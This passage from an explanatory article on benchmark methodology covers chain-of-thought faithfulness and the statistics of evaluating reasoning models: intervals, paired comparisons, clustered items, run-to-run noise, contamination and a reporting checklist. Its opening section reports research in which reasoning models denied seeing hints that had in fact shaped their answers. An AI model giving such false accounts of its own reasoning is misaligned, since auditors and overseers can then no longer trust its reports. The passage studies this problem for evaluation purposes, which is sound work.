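Sceptics hold that nobody should read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. According to Zaman and Srivastava's summary, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) both accept that traces help with communication and with spotting bad behaviour, but warn against relying on them alone. Barez and colleagues want further checks, including causal tests that link the explanation to what happens inside the model. On this view, benchmark developers could still report how many steps are correct, but they should make no claims about the model's actual reasoning until such tests support them.

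The sceptics' case is strongest when a trace contains a false statement about what influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints had demonstrably affected their answers. Incompleteness can explain why a trace omits a hint, but not these denials.

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure and report faithfulness rather than give up on traces. In their May 2026 guide, they also argue that written reasoning is the most practical evidence available, because outsiders usually can't inspect the inside of a frontier model. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the developers of the leading closed models also withhold the raw traces. It still holds for open models, where a tester can edit a trace and let the model continue.

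Their guide ranks claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At the lowest level, a benchmark reports only answers. At the next, it also publishes traces but doesn't test them. At the highest, it checks the steps and reports two figures: the average share of valid steps per trace, and the share of traces in which every step is valid. If each of ten traces has nine valid steps and one invalid step, the first figure is 90% and the second is zero. The guide recommends adding the intervention faithfulness rate wherever possible. It also recommends that builders release the checker and a program that generates new problems. If a benchmark can't support such checks, its builders should describe its scores as task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.

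Both sides want causal tests, and neither accepts an untested trace as proof. They disagree mainly about what it means when a trace omits a hint, and the answer depends partly on why someone is reading the trace. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong sum can use an incomplete trace if changing its steps changes the answer. An auditor checking whether a model favours the user's opinion needs the trace to mention that influence, so a trace that omits it is inadequate for the audit, whatever the reason for the omission.

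A benchmark can serve both readers by separately reporting how often traces mention a hint and how often changes to the trace have the predicted effect. Zaman and Srivastava warn developers against training models just to mention hints. A model could learn to mention a professor's opinion planted in a test question and still leave out the influences that matter in ordinary use.

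## Choosing the sample, computing uncertainty and reporting the result

A benchmark score comes from a limited set of items, often with a single attempt at each, so different items or another attempt would have given a somewhat different score. ReasonIF is a convenient example for estimating the size of this variation because Kwon and colleagues publish how many items of each kind it contains.

### How many items a claim needs

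If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error estimates how far that share typically falls from the model's true rate, meaning its rate over unlimited items of the same kind:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Qwen3-235B scored 25.0% on 300 items, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a margin of 4.9 points, so its true rate is probably between 20% and 30%. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

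| Margin around a score of 25% | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 72 |
| 5 points | 288 |
| 3 points | 800 |
| 2 points | 1,801 |
| 1 point | 7,203 |

ReasonIF is therefore large enough to support its main finding, the gap of about 40 points between responses and traces, but not to detect much smaller differences. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance of 11% has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so it is not distinguishable from the 8.2% expected of a model that ignores every instruction. After Kwon and colleagues trained that model, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, a change well outside the margin of 6 points. Its accuracy also fell from 77% to 73%, but that may have been chance because the margin was 7 points.

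Scores on smaller groups of items are much less precise. Each instruction type has 43 to 56 items, and a score of 50% on 50 items has a margin of error of 14 points. A single instruction type within one question set has about ten items, which raises the margin to 31 points.

### Scores of zero

All six original models scored zero on the 43 capitals items. With p = 0, the standard error is also zero, so the Wald interval has no width and implies that the models could never comply. By the rule of three, a model that never succeeds in n attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, which is 7% here. A model with that rate would fail all 43 items about one time in 23. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 failures in a row.

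The Wilson interval works for any score. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For zero successes in 43 items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 8.2%. This is slightly wider than the range given by the rule of three, because the Wilson interval is two-sided and the rule of three is a one-sided bound. For 75 successes in 300 items, the Wilson interval runs from 20.4% to 30.2%, almost the same as the Wald interval.

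Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples.) With 100 items, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with smaller samples. The Wilson interval contained the true rate about as often as intended, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval on a small benchmark.

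Some scores, such as the F1 score that ProcessBench uses for finding faulty steps, aren't simple averages. For these, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simulation that draws many plausible values for each part of the score and computes the score for each draw. If a checker gets 40 of 100 faulty solutions right and 90 of 100 correct ones, its F1 is 55%, with an interval of roughly 46% to 64%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the accuracy on faulty solutions, so a builder who can collect more labels should collect them for faulty solutions.

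### Correlations across a few question sets

Kwon and colleagues' claim that models comply less on harder questions rests on correlations across five question sets. To test whether a correlation r across n points could be chance, compute:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With five points, t has to exceed 3.18 for significance at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.88. Only two of the six models pass, GPT-OSS-20B (0.991) and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 (0.928). Qwen3-235B's correlation of 0.863 falls short, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.99. Adjusting for trace length uses one degree of freedom, which raises the threshold to 0.95, and only GPT-OSS-20B still passes.

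Testing six models also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. After that correction, only GPT-OSS-20B's unadjusted correlation remains significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every pair of models, not only those an author chose to mention. Six models make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on six instruction types takes 90 tests, of which four or five would come out significant without correction even if no real differences existed.

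All six correlations are positive, which is some evidence. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, and they were independent, all six would agree in sign only 3% of the time. But every model answered the same questions with the same instructions attached, so an unlucky pairing of instructions with questions would push all six in the same direction. Comparing compliance with difficulty item by item would use the data better. Across 300 independent items, a correlation of 0.12 would be significant.

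### Comparing models on the same items

Suppose model A passes 75 of 300 items and model B passes 60, a difference of 5 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could be chance. But both models took the same items, and some items are hard for everyone. If both passed 50 of them, A alone passed 25 and B alone passed 10, the comparison can rest on the 35 items where they differed:

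standard error = √[(share of items that differ − difference²) / n]

That gives a standard error of 1.95 points and a margin of 3.8, so A's lead is probably real. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this gain in precision needs no extra data. Readers can get it only if the benchmark's builders publish each model's result on each item.

Miller also shows how to choose the number of items in advance. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 970 items, even if each model's score on an item never varied between attempts. This assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a benchmark with 300 pass-or-fail items and one attempt at each can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Compliance rates near zero vary less, so ReasonIF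 can probably detect somewhat smaller differences.

### Items that share a source question

A builder could save effort by attaching all six instructions to each of 50 questions. That would make 300 items, but not 300 independent ones, because a question that provokes a long, messy trace is likely to break several instructions. With m items per question, whose results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of:

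√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With six items per question and a correlation of 0.3 between items that share a question, the standard error grows by 58%, and 300 items provide only as much information as 120 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. Items can also share instructions, as in MathIF, where 140 problems use only 15 combinations of three constraints.

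The remedy is to compute the error from whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported margin of 5 points should be between 8 and 12.

### Repeated runs

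Models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n

Here K is the number of attempts at each question. If the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from near 0 to near 100%, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because extra attempts don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Evaluators should average the attempts at each question before computing the error. Counting ten attempts at 300 questions as 3,000 items would make the estimated error far too small.

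A single run on a small mathematics contest can be misleading. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 must be a different measure, perhaps the full spread between runs, because independent answers to the 30 questions of AIME 2024 can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1, and the paper's own results table has none above 8.9 on that exam. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than many published improvements.

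Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a benchmark as small as AIME 2024. They also retested several small models that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over ten runs on AIME 2024, Open-RS3 scored 29.7% and the distilled model it started from scored 28.7%.

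Scores on larger tests also vary between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each setup 30 times. On a question-answering set, the best prompting method beat the second best in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If scores are normally distributed, averaging ten runs of each method would raise that to about 99%.

Some benchmarks are more stable. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), scores from eight runs of Qwen3-8B had standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.65 points at two difficulty levels. A builder can check how much scores vary by running one cheap model several times before deciding how many runs the other models need.

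Evaluations of a training method have another source of noise, because training the same model twice can produce two different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 items. The margin of error implied by 1,000 items was 3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large. A gain of 5 points after one training run is therefore weak evidence for the method, however many items the benchmark has.

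### Settings that move the score

Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. A related setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a given threshold. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much these and other settings changed accuracy on small sets of mathematics problems.

| What they changed | Largest effect on accuracy |
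|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| The computers that ran the model | Up to 8 points |
| The testing software | 22.2% against 17.7% for one model, none for another |

Some of this is leftover noise between runs. The software comparison used three runs per model, and a gap of 4.5 points could easily arise by chance on 30 questions.

Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, results varied between runs in Potatmitis and colleagues' tests and in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated tests of software agents ten times. Possible causes include the way a provider's servers batch requests. Miller also objects that setting the temperature to zero can shift the average and increase the differences between questions. For example, a question that a model would get right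 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples.

Kwon and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.5 to make the comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues would instead tune both settings for each model. Tuning shows a model's best performance, but the tester has to tune on items separate from the test set. Otherwise, the model whose settings happen to suit the test items best will rank first.

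Token limits can distort compliance as well as accuracy. ReasonIF and MathIF both stop outputs at 16,384 tokens, and a ReasonIF trace that reaches the limit can't end with the required disclaimer or close its JSON bracket. Truncation could therefore explain part of the drop in compliance on harder questions in both benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues used twice that limit and found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on long problems.

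Every results table should also include the effort level. When Potatmitis and colleagues raised it on three models, the models used more tokens but the quality didn't reliably change, unlike in some of the tests described earlier. They also found that clearer prompts and better answer-reading programs raised average scores but didn't reduce the variation between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving out a model's chat template, the standard format for its input, lowered accuracy. A builder can try several wordings on a few items and report the range of scores.

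### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has been trained on its items or on similar ones. Nwadike and colleagues call the first test-data contamination and the second task contamination. ReasonIF is vulnerable to both. Its contest questions are public and date from 2022 to 2024, and a model that remembers an answer may write a shorter trace and so meet a word limit by accident. Training on its six instruction types is probably the greater risk, since it can raise the score far more than it improves compliance with new instructions.

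One way to detect contamination is to compare scores on an old exam with scores on a newer one of the same kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning scored much lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and inferred that these models had overfitted to the older exam. But the starting models' scores fell too, so the 2025 exam may have been harder. Checking whether each trained model kept its gain over its starting model on the newer exam is more informative.

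| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 points | +8.0 points |
| Oat-Zero-7B | +7.3 points | +0.1 points |
| LIMR | +10.0 points | −0.9 points |

DeepScaleR kept its gain, but Oat-Zero-7B and LIMR lost theirs, which is consistent with overfitting. However, those two models and their shared starting model all scored below 9% on the 2025 exam, which may have been too hard to show a real difference between them.

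A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. Scores of 98% and 99% on 300 items differ by three items, and a few wrong labels could reverse the order. Items can also be too hard to separate models. When ReasonIF came out, all six models tested failed all 90 JSON and capitals items, so only the other 210 items could separate them. The 90 items are still worth keeping because a later model may pass some of them.

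Freshly generated items, like the program-checked problems described earlier, help with both problems. But the paired comparison can't be used on scores from different draws, because the items differ. Losing that comparison may make little difference. *DERELAB* (2026), a generated test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, tested eight models on 20 separate draws, and over 94% of the variation in accuracy was shared across the draws, though the test used only easy items. Fresh items also don't prevent task contamination, since a developer can train on the generator's output.

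A benchmark builder can publish a fixed set of test items for comparisons over time and also draw a new set for each round of testing. Running a few older models on the new set shows whether it is harder or easier than earlier sets.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. The benchmarks came from six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts answered a set of questions about each.

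- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured it.
- 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate because only one expert assessed most of the papers. On the 46 papers that two experts assessed, their agreement was moderate (0.52, corrected for chance). Still, no plausible error rate would raise the 16% to a majority. The review also predates most benchmarks for reasoning models.

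Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the property, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. Several apply directly to ReasonIF, which reuses five question sets, including AIME. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME is taken without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and results on them are weak evidence of how models handle larger numbers. They also advise separately testing any skill that an item requires but isn't meant to measure. ReasonIF's response version partly does this by showing whether a model can write JSON at all.

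They apply the list to GSM8K as an example. The benchmark has a clear definition, newly written questions, and results from several runs with standard deviations. But it has no private items or error analysis, and models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests contamination.

### A checklist for a published benchmark

Most of these checks take a few minutes with the paper and its data.

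| Look for | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| The exact text that each instruction or label covers | Taking a misread instruction for an inability to comply |
| The score of a model that ignores the instruction | Crediting a model for reasoning in English when asked to |
| The number of items behind every score, including subgroups | Ranking models on ten items |
| Wilson or Bayesian intervals | Reading 0 out of 43 as proof that a model can never comply |
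| Each model's result on each item | Missing a real difference that a paired comparison would show |
| Errors computed by source question | Counting 50 questions with six instructions each as 300 independent items |
| Several runs, and several training runs for claims about training | Mistaking a lucky run for an improvement |
| A correction for the number of comparisons | Presenting one chance result out of 90 as a finding |
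| Temperature, effort level, token limit and the share of outputs cut short | Blaming the model for an answer that the limit cut off |
| Accuracy and trace length beside compliance | Rewarding a trace that contains no reasoning |
| Agreement between experts, and the judge model's error rates | Taking a lenient judge for a strong model |
| Separate scores for different kinds of instruction | Treating models with opposite strengths as equal |
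| A sample of failures that people have read | Counting a fault in the checker as a fault in the model |
| Private items, or a newer version of the test | Mistaking memory or practice for general ability |
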